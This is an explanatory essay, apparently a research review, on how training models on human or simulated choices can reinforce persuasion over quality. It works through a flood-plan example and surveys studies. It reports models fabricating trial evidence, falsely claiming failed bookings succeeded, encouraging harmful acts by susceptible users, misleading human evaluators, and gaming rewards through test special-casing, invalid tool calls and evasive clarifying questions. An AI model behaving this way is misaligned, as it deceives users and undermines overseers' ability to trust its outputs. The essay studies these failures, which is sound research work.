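The share rises by 4.5 percentage points in the first round, 17 in the fifth and less than 2 in the tenth. The rise is small early and late in the process because nearly all the plans are then of one kind, so their appeal varies little. An auditor who checked after one year could easily miss the problem. Smaller batches slow the change. With ten candidates, the share reaches 8.8% after the first round, fairly close to the 9.5% above. With two, it reaches only 6.6% after the first round and 53% after the tenth, instead of 98%.

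If the supplier never trained the model on the official's choices, 9.5% of the winning plans would be embellished every year. Without an official choosing, when the first plan written is the one used, a model that never trained on the choices still embellishes 5% of the time, compared with 98% for a model that went through ten rounds of training.

### Filtering and training compared

Shapira and colleagues derived a formula for preference training to go with their best-of-N result. Their Theorem 1 covers any measurable feature *g* of an output. When the regularisation is 1/*t*, it is

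average of *g* after training − average of *g* before = Cov(*g*, *A*^t) / average of *A*^t,

where the covariance and the average on the right come from the base policy. The proof follows the same steps as the one for best-of-N, with *A*^t as the weight.

In the flood example, after ten rounds, *A*^t is 1,024 for embellished plans and 1 for plain ones. Its average is 52.15 and its covariance with embellishment is 48.6. Dividing the covariance by the average gives a shift of 93 percentage points, which raises the rate of embellishment from 5% to 98%, as before.

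Training on past choices can change how common a feature is even if the choosers don't care about it, as long as it is correlated with something they do care about. Ferbach and colleagues demonstrated this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and cats. In each round their model generated 50,000 images, and they kept 2,500, favouring images that a classifier could label with confidence. They did not reward any particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the mix of classes became steadily more uneven. Similarly, if officials like short plans and wetland plans tend to be long, training on their choices could reduce the number of wetland plans.

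The best-of-N theorem also expresses the shift in a feature as a covariance, between the feature and a power of the reward quantile. Like the training weight, this power increases with the score, so filtering and training usually move a feature in the same direction. Without running the training, a supplier can therefore forecast that training on a frozen proposer's winners would generally start to reinforce the features overrepresented among them. The forecast is less reliable for strong training, because a few outputs with extremely high scores can dominate the average of *A*^t and reverse the direction of the shift, as a few superb plain plans did in the best-of-N example.

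Only training makes the shift persist and accumulate. Training can also carry a habit to new prompts, because a model uses the same weights for every prompt. The formulas above treat each prompt separately, so they do not predict what happens on prompts that no official has judged. Chaudhry's GRPO models trained on 100 puzzles or fewer and then got 74–79% of 300 new ones right, compared with 67% for the base model.

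A superficial habit also transferred in another run, where Chaudhry rewarded any answer that ended by stating a result, whether or not the result was correct. The share of sampled answers with an explicit answer line rose from 77% to 99%. Accuracy fell from 67% to 64% when the model always took its most likely next token, but rose when the model sampled at random. This was a single run, but it suggests that a model could learn from choices about flood plans to embellish its proposals, and then embellish a hospital plan too.

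Unlike filtering, training can also make a type of plan common when the base policy almost never produced it. If a plan that the base policy writes once in a million attempts had twice the appeal of the others, 20 rounds of the idealised loop would make it about half of all plans. But the formula assumes unlimited samples. A supplier who collects 10,000 plans in the first year has only a 1% chance of getting even one plan of this type, and cannot reinforce a plan that never appears.

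Reinforcement learning can sometimes get around this by exploring in stages, because it keeps drawing new outputs from the updated model. For example, if three persuasive habits each appear independently in 1% of plans, all three appear together in one plan in a million. If officials reward each habit on its own, training might raise each to 90%, and 73% of plans would then have all three.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens. According to Tang and colleagues, some think reinforcement learning only sharpens what the base model could already do, while others think it can produce new patterns of reasoning. Chaudhry's results support the first view. With 64 attempts at each of 100 puzzles, the base model solved 98 and the GRPO models solved about 96 on average, so training had mostly made occasional successes reliable. But the base model solved so many of the puzzles that the test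 left little room for new abilities to show. Tang and colleagues found that training on rejected answers produced the most word sequences that had not appeared before, but a new word sequence is not necessarily a new strategy. Sharpening alone is enough to cause trouble for the city, because it can make an occasional sales pitch routine.

### Mixing in original data

A supplier can limit the drift by adding data from the original distribution in every round, such as plans that people wrote or plans from the first version of the model. If half of each round's data is original and *q* is the current share of embellished plans, the next share is

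½ × 0.05 + ½ × 2*q* / (1 + *q*).

This stops changing when *q* reaches about 17%. Other proportions of original data give very different results:

| Original data in each round | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.5% | 63% | 98% | 100% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 48% | 78% | 81% |
| 25% | 8.4% | 31% | 50% | 54% |
| 50% | 7.3% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
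| 90% | 5.5% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

A small amount of original data mostly delays the spread of embellishment. While embellishment is rare, each round multiplies its rate by about twice the share of data that comes from winners, so it spreads whenever winners supply more than half the data. With 25% original data, the eventual rate would be close to 50% even if the original model almost never embellished.

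These figures assume the limit of many candidates. In that limit, Zhao and colleagues proved that mixing in original data leads to a single stable outcome under certain conditions, which the flood example meets. For a finite number of candidates, K, their proof requires more than (K − 1)/K of the data to be original, which is over 90% for batches of ten. It is not known whether the process always settles with less original data.

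Ferbach and colleagues compare mixing in original data to the KL penalty in RLHF, which also keeps a model near its starting point. The penalty prevents shifts from accumulating if every round penalises divergence from the original model, because the ideal solution is then the same in round ten as in round one. If the penalty instead applies to divergence from the previous version, each round builds on the last one's result, and the shifts multiply as they do in the loop without original data.

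The original data can be weighted toward classes at risk of becoming too rare, rather than matching the original distribution. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, tried to keep four classes of CIFAR-10 images at 8% or more of a model's output while simulated users preferred airplanes. When half of each round's data was real and evenly spread across the ten classes, all four fell short. When the real data was concentrated on the classes at risk, all four stayed above 8%, even though only a third of the data was real. This mix cost slightly more because the researchers had assumed that images of those classes were expensive to collect.

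### Imperfect training and changing tastes

The formulas assume that each new model reproduces the winners' distribution exactly. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in *The Alignment Game* and acknowledge that it leaves out optimisation error, noise and forgetting. Wei and colleagues tested the loop by training an image model. In each of 20 rounds, the model generated 10,000 pictures, and they fine-tuned it on 5,000 selected according to the simulated users' taste. Airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95%. When real pictures made up 90% of the training data, all ten classes stayed near their original shares.

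The simulated preference was extreme, with an airplane almost 150 times as appealing as a typical picture of something else. With exact refitting, airplanes would have made up about 94% of the pictures after one round. Their share rose gradually instead, which suggests that imperfect training slowed the process without preventing it. Chaudhry's language models also changed less than exact refitting might suggest. When the model chose its most likely tokens, its accuracy on new puzzles was 66–70% after one round of fine-tuning on correct answers, about the same as before.

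Real choosers also disagree. Zhao and colleagues added random variation in taste and found that the loop follows average appeal, which can differ from what most people prefer. Suppose nine officials in ten are indifferent to embellishment and the tenth finds an embellished plan 11 times as appealing as a plain one. The average appeal of an embellished plan is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2, so embellishment spreads as fast as it would if every official had the mild preference in the example above. This overstates the effect somewhat, because their model draws a new taste for every plan, as if a different official scored each one. If one official judges the whole batch, embellished plans make up 8.2% after the first round instead of 9.5%, and their share then grows much more slowly because the official who likes embellishment makes only a tenth of the choices.

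Zhao and colleagues also proved that the loop is unstable without original data. Two equally appealing styles keep their relative shares forever, but if one gains the slightest advantage, it eventually takes over. The takeover can be slow. A style whose odds grow by 1% a round needs about 590 rounds to go from 5% of plans to 95%.

Some choosers may be dishonest. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) considered a company that pays people to make bad choices on a rival's platform. They found that the rival's model still improves by honest users' standards if an output's appeal to those users has a positive covariance with its appeal to the saboteurs. If the covariance is negative, improvement is not guaranteed.

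In the flood example, suppose honest officials find plain plans twice as appealing as embellished ones, but one choice in five is made by contractors who find embellished plans ten times as appealing as plain ones. In the many-candidate limit, the share of embellished plans rises from 5% to 9% in the first round and settles near 31%, even though officials who prefer plain plans make four choices in five. If half of the training data is original, the final share falls to about 10%, which is still twice the starting rate. This agrees with Wei and Zhang's conclusion that adding real data is not a sufficient defence.

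Tastes can also change in response to the model. Officials who have read embellished plans for years may come to expect them. Wei and colleagues modelled this by letting users' preferences drift towards whatever the model currently produces. Without original data, the process can have many different outcomes, and an output with a large enough initial lead comes to dominate. In their experiments, this pattern held when preferences drifted slowly, and users ended up with whichever they had preferred at the start, airplanes or cats.

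They proved that with enough original data, there is only one outcome, wherever the users' tastes begin. But the proof uses worst-case bounds, so at the settings of their experiment it applies only if winners make up less than one ten-billionth of the training data. The experiment was stable with 10%, so it is better evidence of how much original data a supplier would need.

A model's owner may filter outputs by its own preferences before the public sees them. Falahati and colleagues studied a loop in which the owner chooses first and users then choose from what remains. If some outputs are favourites of both, eventually only those survive. If the two share no favourites, the surviving outputs come from the owner's favourites, and users' choices affect only which of these remain. They also proved that when owner and users disagree, no loop of this kind can at once preserve both sides' distinctive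 favourites, give both sides equal influence and make the outcome independent of the starting model. These results describe the limit of infinitely many rounds, where the original data is a negligible share of the training data, so they indicate a direction more than they forecast an outcome.

In RLHF, the reward model that stands in for the chooser can also change, because developers often retrain it on the proposer's latest outputs. Retraining is meant to correct the reward model's mistakes, but Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) showed in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that it can reinforce them. Standard training ignores how the proposer's current outputs will affect later scores. The proposer can then move towards outputs that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those outputs can preserve the error. In small simulations, this was most likely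 when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preference.

Gauthier and colleagues also fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 steps on the best of eight answers, with another language model in place of the human. A version that corrected for its influence on the reward model beat the standard version in 63% of the comparisons that had a winner. That correction used the true preferences, which a developer would not have. A version that had to estimate the error won 55%. Since each comparison was between two trained models, the results show that the correction helped, but not how far the standard version had deteriorated.

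Most of these studies follow a single model that learns only from its own outputs and a fixed stock of original data. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analysed two models that also train on each other's outputs. For an isolated model, using more human-selected data always brings it closer to its users' preferences in the long run. With two models, it can move a model further from those preferences, because a change in one model's outputs alters the other's training data, and the other's outputs then alter the first's. A city whose officials choose carefully could therefore still get worse plans if its model and a neighbouring city's model learn from each other's published proposals.

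## When does training on choices teach persuasion instead of quality?

Training on officials' choices reinforces whatever the winning flood plans tend to have in common, so it can teach the model to write better plans, more persuasive ones, or both. Persuasion here means anything that makes a plan more likely to win without making it better, such as embellishment.

Training on choices teaches persuasion only if the model sometimes writes persuasive plans, officials favour those plans by more than their quality deserves, the weight update credits the persuasive writing, and training goes on long enough for the credit to add up. Shapira and colleagues derived a formula, a special case of their covariance result, that shows how most of these conditions combine. For a feature that each plan either has or lacks, the change in its share after *t* rounds is

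*p* × (1 − *p*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *m*,

where *p* is the share of the base policy's plans that have the feature, and *m*₁, *m*₀ and *m* are the average values of *A*^t among plans with the feature, plans without it and all plans.

In the flood example, where embellishment doubles a plan's appeal, the share of embellished plans rises in the first round by 0.05 × 0.95 × (2 − 1) / 1.05, or 4.5 percentage points, as before. The share doesn't change if no plan is embellished, if every plan is, or if embellished and plain plans are equally appealing. The formula assumes a perfect update, so it can't show which parts of a winning plan training reinforces.

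### Whether the model writes persuasive plans

One round of training would raise the share of embellished plans by 17 percentage points if the model already embellished half of them, but by only 0.1 points if it embellished one in a thousand. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect almost disappears when the base policy nearly always gives the same answer whatever the user believes. If a model nearly always explains that muscle can't turn into fat, raters see almost no answers that agree with a user who thinks it can, so they have almost none to reward.

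A low starting rate of persuasion gives only limited protection, because persuasion comes in degrees. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model behaved well at first in nearly all of their settings, but within a few rounds it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rewarded encouragement.

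The training method found such replies only by random sampling, and the researchers think it worked by reinforcing subtle differences among initially harmless replies. Similarly, a model that never invents a letter of support will still describe some of its flood plans more warmly than others, and officials' choices can reinforce that warmth.

### Why choosers overvalue persuasion

When training is weak, the sign of *m*₁ − *m*₀ matches the sign of the reward gap. Shapira and colleagues trace that gap to the people whose comparisons trained the reward model. The gap depends on how these raters judged mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and average over all the pairs. If the average is positive, a reward model that reproduces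 the raters' preferences exactly will give agreeing answers the higher average score. If the reward model is approximate, the average has to be large enough to outweigh the model's errors.

Averaging log-odds can give a different answer from counting wins. Suppose officials choose an embellished plan 60% of the time over 90% of plain plans. The other 10% of plain plans are outstanding and beat an embellished plan 99% of the time. The log-odds of choosing the embellished plan are 0.41 and −4.60, and their weighted average is about −0.09. The reward gap therefore favours plain plans, although officials are more likely to choose the embellished plan over nine out of ten plain plans.

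Raters may favour an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, even if they know it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues, cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that raters were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may also share the user's mistake. If they often do, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than using separate raters. The conjecture would also apply to an official who writes the brief and then picks the plan.

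In preference training, a higher reward for wrong answers can accurately reflect what raters liked, whereas in training where a program checks the answers, it is a fault in the program. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tried each scored agreeing with the user above correcting them on roughly 30–40% of questions. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer than when the user suggested a wrong answer at the outset. Although the reward models favoured corrections on most questions, a model was more sycophantic across the full set after reinforcement learning than before it.

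### A prosecutor and a simulated juror

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models purely to change someone's mind, with no reward for quality. The cases came from records of criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence for each case. It had three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger language model, that the defendant was guilty. After each turn, the juror gave a probability of guilt.

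The reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for following the required format. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 cases for 100 steps of GRPO, and kept another 100 cases for testing. They prompted the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented. Neutral jurors began at a 50% probability of guilt, while stubborn jurors began at 10% and had instructions to update reluctantly.

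Training increased the average rise in the stubborn juror's confidence in guilt from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The largest possible rise was 0.90, so both trained models left the juror about 96% sure of guilt on average.

Over the same training, claims with no basis in the evidence rose from about one per case to more than six. In one case the trained prosecutor cited a surveillance video from a public house, which no trial before 1914 could have had. The number of different misaligned strategies per case rose by more than 25%. They included distorting real evidence, misstating the burden of proof and telling the juror outright what to believe. The auditor that counted them was the same language model that played the juror, but human annotators agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts in the 30 games they reviewed.

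The 4-billion-parameter model fabricated evidence in nearly 100% of games after training against a stubborn juror, compared with 73% after training against a neutral one. Presumably, honest evidence stopped being enough sooner when the juror was hard to persuade. The comparison also comes close to the causal test for a learned incentive, because the researchers changed the chooser before training and the trained model behaved differently.

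The habit carried over to tasks outside the training, in which the model played a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house or a nutritionist advising a patient. Both models fabricated substantially more claims in these roles, and the larger model's count more than doubled. Qwen3-14B, which is larger still, showed a similar pattern.

The juror's instructions contributed to these results. They warned that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but said that everything revealed would be true. A juror who believed this had good reason to take an invented witness seriously. City officials are in much the same position if they assume every figure in a plan is accurate, but not if they have engineers to check the figures.

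Honest arguments also earned reward. Across 8,800 games, Wei and colleagues measured how strongly each of 42 persuasion strategies was associated with a higher final probability of guilt, after adjusting for the case, the prompt and the model. Misrepresentation, false information and telling the juror what to believe had some of the strongest associations, but several strategies they classed as legitimate, including logical argument, also had positive associations. These correlations don't establish how well each strategy would work alone, but they suggest that the models could have improved without fabricating, and that nothing in the reward steered them towards the honest strategies.

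A fabricated claim is a lie if the model can tell that the evidence doesn't support it, and a hallucination if it can't. To separate the two, the researchers collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training. They then asked versions of the model from all three stages whether each claim about the case was true. They asked this either outside the trial or during an interruption in which the judge required a truthful answer.

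Later versions of the models were worse at recognising false claims, even though claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false. The models also made more mistakes in the middle of a trial than outside it. Wei and colleagues conclude that the fabrications came from both deception and hallucination. The answers given outside the trial are better evidence of hallucination, because a model that tells the judge its claim is true might be continuing a deception. Hallucination can't be the whole explanation, because training models to recognise fabrications, which the researchers tested as a possible remedy, made recognition almost perfect but barely changed the use of misaligned strategies.

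### Simulated customers, voters and users

The flood official compares plans, and a better plan has some chance of winning on its merits. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied choices of this kind by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each of 1,024 items per task, each model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with short biographies each picked the one they preferred. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the majority's choice. In another version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

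The trained models usually beat the originals, winning up to 57.5% of comparisons. The table shows how often a GPT-4o auditor found each problem before and after the training that included the audience's reasons.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
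| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou describe the largest of these changes as a 188.6% increase in disinformation, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Most of the others range from a few tenths of a percentage point to about three points. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to 13.

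Success and harm did not always increase together, either. Qwen's trained sales pitches were misleading more often but won hardly any more comparisons, while Llama's trained posts won more often and contained less disinformation. El and Zou also count populism as a sign of misalignment, which is debatable because a populist statement can accurately describe what a candidate believes.

Another version of the experiment described the audience by age, sex, education and income instead of with biographies. The trained models gained at least as much popularity overall as they had with the biographies, but the harms were less consistent. Misrepresentation and populism still rose by an average of 18% and 19% relative to their starting rates. On average, disinformation in campaign statements did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The reward-gap condition would predict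 this if the two audiences had different tastes.

Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward deception. In one setting, a user asks the model to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users gave poor ratings to replies that mentioned the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to raise doubts about whether the trip was a good idea. The experiment shows how a model responds to such users, but it is weak evidence about how often real users reward deception.

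In their most worrying result, from a setting that resembled therapy, they made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell them apart because the prompt described each user's character, and the result held even when the prompt did not call them gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original. The same kinds of behaviour emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

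An average over all choosers can therefore hide the problem. If one flood official in fifty rewards embellishment and the model can recognise that official from the style of the brief, training can teach it to embellish only for that official.

### Evidence from people

El and Zou checked one of their results with human buyers, who compared sales pitches by the original Llama model with pitches by the trained one. The buyers chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so what the model learned from a simulated audience also worked on people. Little of this advantage can have come from misrepresentation, which had risen by only 0.3 percentage points for that model. Even if every additional misleading pitch had won, the effect would have been well under one point. The buyers mostly preferred something else about the trained pitches, perhaps clearer writing or a sales technique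 that the auditor did not count as misleading.

The best-known evidence that preference training teaches models to mislead people is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In the first task, a model based on Llama-2-7B answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The researchers trained one version against a reward model built from human judgements of such arguments, and another against a reward model built from data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers to prompts the users write.

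In the second task, a model wrote programs and earned reward for passing the two simplest tests available, which stood in for the quick tests that people tend to write. The researchers then paid people to judge whether the outputs were correct, giving them three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before | Wrong outputs that people accepted, after |
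| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose, but correctness barely changed. The people judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so laziness does not explain their mistakes. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. They took this as evidence that the flawed reward had caused the problem.

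Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and concluded, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that major bugs may account for much of the result. Carroll, who had also led the study of simulated users with Williams, did not doubt that feedback can teach manipulation. Chandna and colleagues found that in the question-answering task, the code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The model therefore had little chance of learning to be right and could earn more reward mainly by being convincing.

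The critics reran the version that used Chatbot Arena preferences. With a newer model and minor changes to make the set-up more realistic, the misleading behaviour disappeared, although the model still learned little that was useful. After they also fixed the bugs, training appeared to improve the model's accuracy greatly. They did not rerun the other two versions, so the programming result has been neither confirmed nor overturned. They say they do not dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead.

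The original result and the failed replication both help predict when training will teach persuasion. A model that can improve its answers may gain more approval by doing so, even from a chooser who is easy to fool. A model that can't improve its answers can gain more approval only through persuasion. A flood-planning model would also have to rely on persuasion if it had no data on tides or ground levels, or if officials couldn't recognise a better plan when they saw it.

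In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) used preference data from people to train a model to persuade, then tested it on people. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been altered to refuse fewer requests and trained it in three stages. First, they fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites to remove its remaining reluctance to write persuasive text. Second, they fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments. Third, they applied a variant of DPO to pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' opinions more than the other. They then asked 835 people for their views on ten political issues before and after reading texts from one of the three stages, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source.

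Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments raised the average opinion change from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale, an effect of 0.30 standard deviations. Preference training raised it only to 0.185, and the difference from 0.178 could easily be due to chance. So preference training, which increases the probability of more persuasive arguments, did not make the model measurably more persuasive than fine-tuning did.

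But this was a weak test of the method. The preference pairs came from the same dataset as the fine-tuning examples, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. The pairs also consisted of arguments by other writers, so the model got no feedback on its own attempts. The researchers chose the training settings for coherent output rather than persuasiveness. With about 175 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the added effect runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations, and its upper end is close to the whole effect of the fine-tuning stage.

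Another reason for caution is that GPT-4's personalised arguments moved people no more than the neutral text did. Other studies have found GPT-4 persuasive under similar conditions, a result that Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge they could not reproduce.

Experiments with simulated choosers show large effects more clearly than experiments with people do, partly because a simulated juror or user can reward the same weakness thousands of times, whereas a person might get tired or suspicious. El and Zou note that real users can also draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabricated claims. Williams and colleagues add that human evidence is scarce because repeatedly deploying a model that might learn to manipulate its users would be costly and ethically difficult.

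### Which parts of a winner get the credit

An official's choice shows which plan won but not why. GRPO gives every token in a plan the same weight, and fine-tuning on winners also reinforces the whole text. Over many choices, features that appeared in winners by chance appear about as often in losers, so their effects cancel out. But training keeps reinforcing a glowing introduction if officials like it, or if good plans tend to have one.

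More detailed feedback may not solve the problem. An official could explain that the drainage scheme decided the choice, but if the audience likes exaggeration, its reasons can teach exaggeration too. One version of El and Zou's training used the audience's reasons in a similar way. On average, its models won slightly more often than those trained on choices alone, and the effects on misaligned behaviour were similar.

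Training can also reinforce text that the chooser never sees, such as the reasoning many models write before they answer. In El and Zou's experiment, the audience saw only the final message, but the researchers also fine-tuned the model on the reasoning behind each winning message. If the reasoning was about how to win people over, training reinforces that kind of reasoning even when the message is honest.

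Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found that training can make a model cheat more often even when every training example has a good outcome. They used coding problems in which one test was wrong, so a model could cheat by writing code that handled the faulty test as a special case. They generated solutions with a prompt that encouraged cheating, kept only the solutions that did not cheat, and fine-tuned the model on those without the prompt. Although all 146 examples ended in honest code, GPT-4o-mini cheated more often after this training than before.

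The reasoning in the examples probably explains the effect. About half of it mentioned a test, and about a third stated an intention to pass the tests. Azarbal and colleagues suggest that training reinforced the habit of thinking about the tests, which sometimes led to cheating on new problems. They read many of the examples by hand and removed two or three cheating solutions that an automatic check had missed. They had also seen the effect in an earlier multiple-choice version, which needed no such check.

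The result depended on the model. When the researchers trained other models on the same examples, GPT-4o cheated more than before, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often, cheated less. All of them cheated more when the researchers removed the encouraging prompt from the training data than when they left it in.

Readers of the post raised two objections to the explanation. The first was that the researchers had not trained a model on the code without the reasoning, which would be the most direct test of whether the reasoning was responsible. Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable. The second was that training makes a piece of reasoning more likely through whatever change to the weights is easiest, and that change need not strengthen the process that originally produced the reasoning. The experiment supports the claim that models learn the reasoning they see in training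 examples, but it is weaker evidence about whether training strengthens the motives behind that reasoning.

The flood planners would face this risk if the supplier asked the model for plans "that will convince the council", then removed that instruction when training it on the winning plans. Even if officials rejected every embellished plan, the model might learn to approach each new brief by working out what would convince the council.

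Williams and colleagues found something similar when they used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the therapy and political settings, the model still learned to give harmful replies consistently, although the only examples left were borderline ones that the filter had judged harmless. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

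Training on replies alone can change how a model reasons, too. Williams and colleagues never trained their models on written reasoning. When they asked a trained model to reason before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice, usually as being for the user's own good.

### How much training it takes

In simulations, a small amount of training on choices was enough to teach persuasion. Williams and colleagues' models changed within a few rounds, El and Zou trained on their data only once, and the prosecutors were trained for 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The models were all fairly small, and the simulated choosers gave plentiful, consistent feedback. By contrast, a city might produce a few dozen choices a year, from officials who disagree with each other.

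The number of choices affects whether training teaches a model to embellish, as a rough example shows. Suppose officials compare plans two at a time, 5% of plans are embellished, and an embellished plan beats a plain one two times out of three. Only 9.5% of pairs contain one plan of each kind, and only those pairs provide information about embellishment. A city that makes 30 comparisons a year will have about three such pairs. There is a 26% chance that the embellished plan loses in at least two of the three, in which case the year's training would push the model slightly towards plain plans.

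About 300 comparisons will yield around 30 informative pairs, and embellished plans will win 20 of them on average. If officials had no preference, embellished plans would win at least 20 only about 5% of the time, so the training data will usually contain a recognisable preference for embellishment. One city would take ten years to produce this much data, but a supplier that pooled the choices of 300 such cities would have it in less than two weeks.

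## What has happened in products that train on users' choices?

Commercial products can collect users' choices very quickly. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Tab, a feature of the Cursor code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Companies that train on choices like these usually report that people accepted more suggestions, clicked more often or stayed longer. Those figures could rise because the proposals improved, because the model stopped making proposals people would have refused, or because it became more persuasive.

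### Code that programmers keep

Programmers accept a Tab suggestion by pressing the Tab key, and Cursor updates the model's weights on both accepted and rejected suggestions. It takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. Jackson and colleagues explain the reward with a simplified version, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

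0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance, and nothing otherwise. GitHub's Copilot, a rival product, filtered suggestions to deal with the same problem, according to a 2022 analysis that Jackson and colleagues cite. A small separate model computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing when the score was below 15%. Cursor instead wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing bad suggestions.

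Cursor's new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if programmers accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model (Cursor does not publish the real rate), they would accept about 303 of the 790 that the new model would make in the same situations. Rejections would fall from 700 to about 487.

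Making fewer suggestions could explain almost all of this. If the model had dropped 210 suggestions that programmers were going to reject and left the others unchanged, the acceptance rate would have risen by 27%. A model is unlikely to identify those suggestions so precisely, so the remaining ones probably improved a little too. Cursor was aiming for fewer interruptions, which are a real benefit. But the rise in the acceptance rate is weak evidence that the model writes better code, and no evidence that it has become more persuasive.

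A model can also raise its acceptance rate by making lots of easy suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many of the accepted characters stay in the code, and reports a 20% increase on that measure for its newer model.

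Cursor uses a similar measure for Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks. The programmer's choice is less explicit than pressing a key, because they simply keep or remove the agent's edit and may send a complaint. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns these responses into rewards and updates the weights, which lets it release a new version as often as every five hours. Each version must first pass automatic tests. In a comparison with randomly assigned users, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%.

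An edit that the programmer keeps is better evidence of quality than a suggestion accepted in a second, because the programmer has had a chance to run the code. This evidence is still imperfect, since programmers also keep bugs they don't notice. The faster responses may also have reduced complaints.

Jackson and colleagues report two cases in which the agent exploited its reward. In the first, Cursor discarded every training example in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. On tasks where the agent was likely to fail, a valid attempt risked a negative reward and an invalid call carried no penalty, so the agent began making invalid calls on those tasks. Cursor describes this as deliberate, but ordinary training updates could produce it without any plan, because making failed attempts less likely makes invalid calls more likely. Cursor fixed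 the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the second case, the agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some of the questions were presumably useful, but the share of responses containing an edit fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

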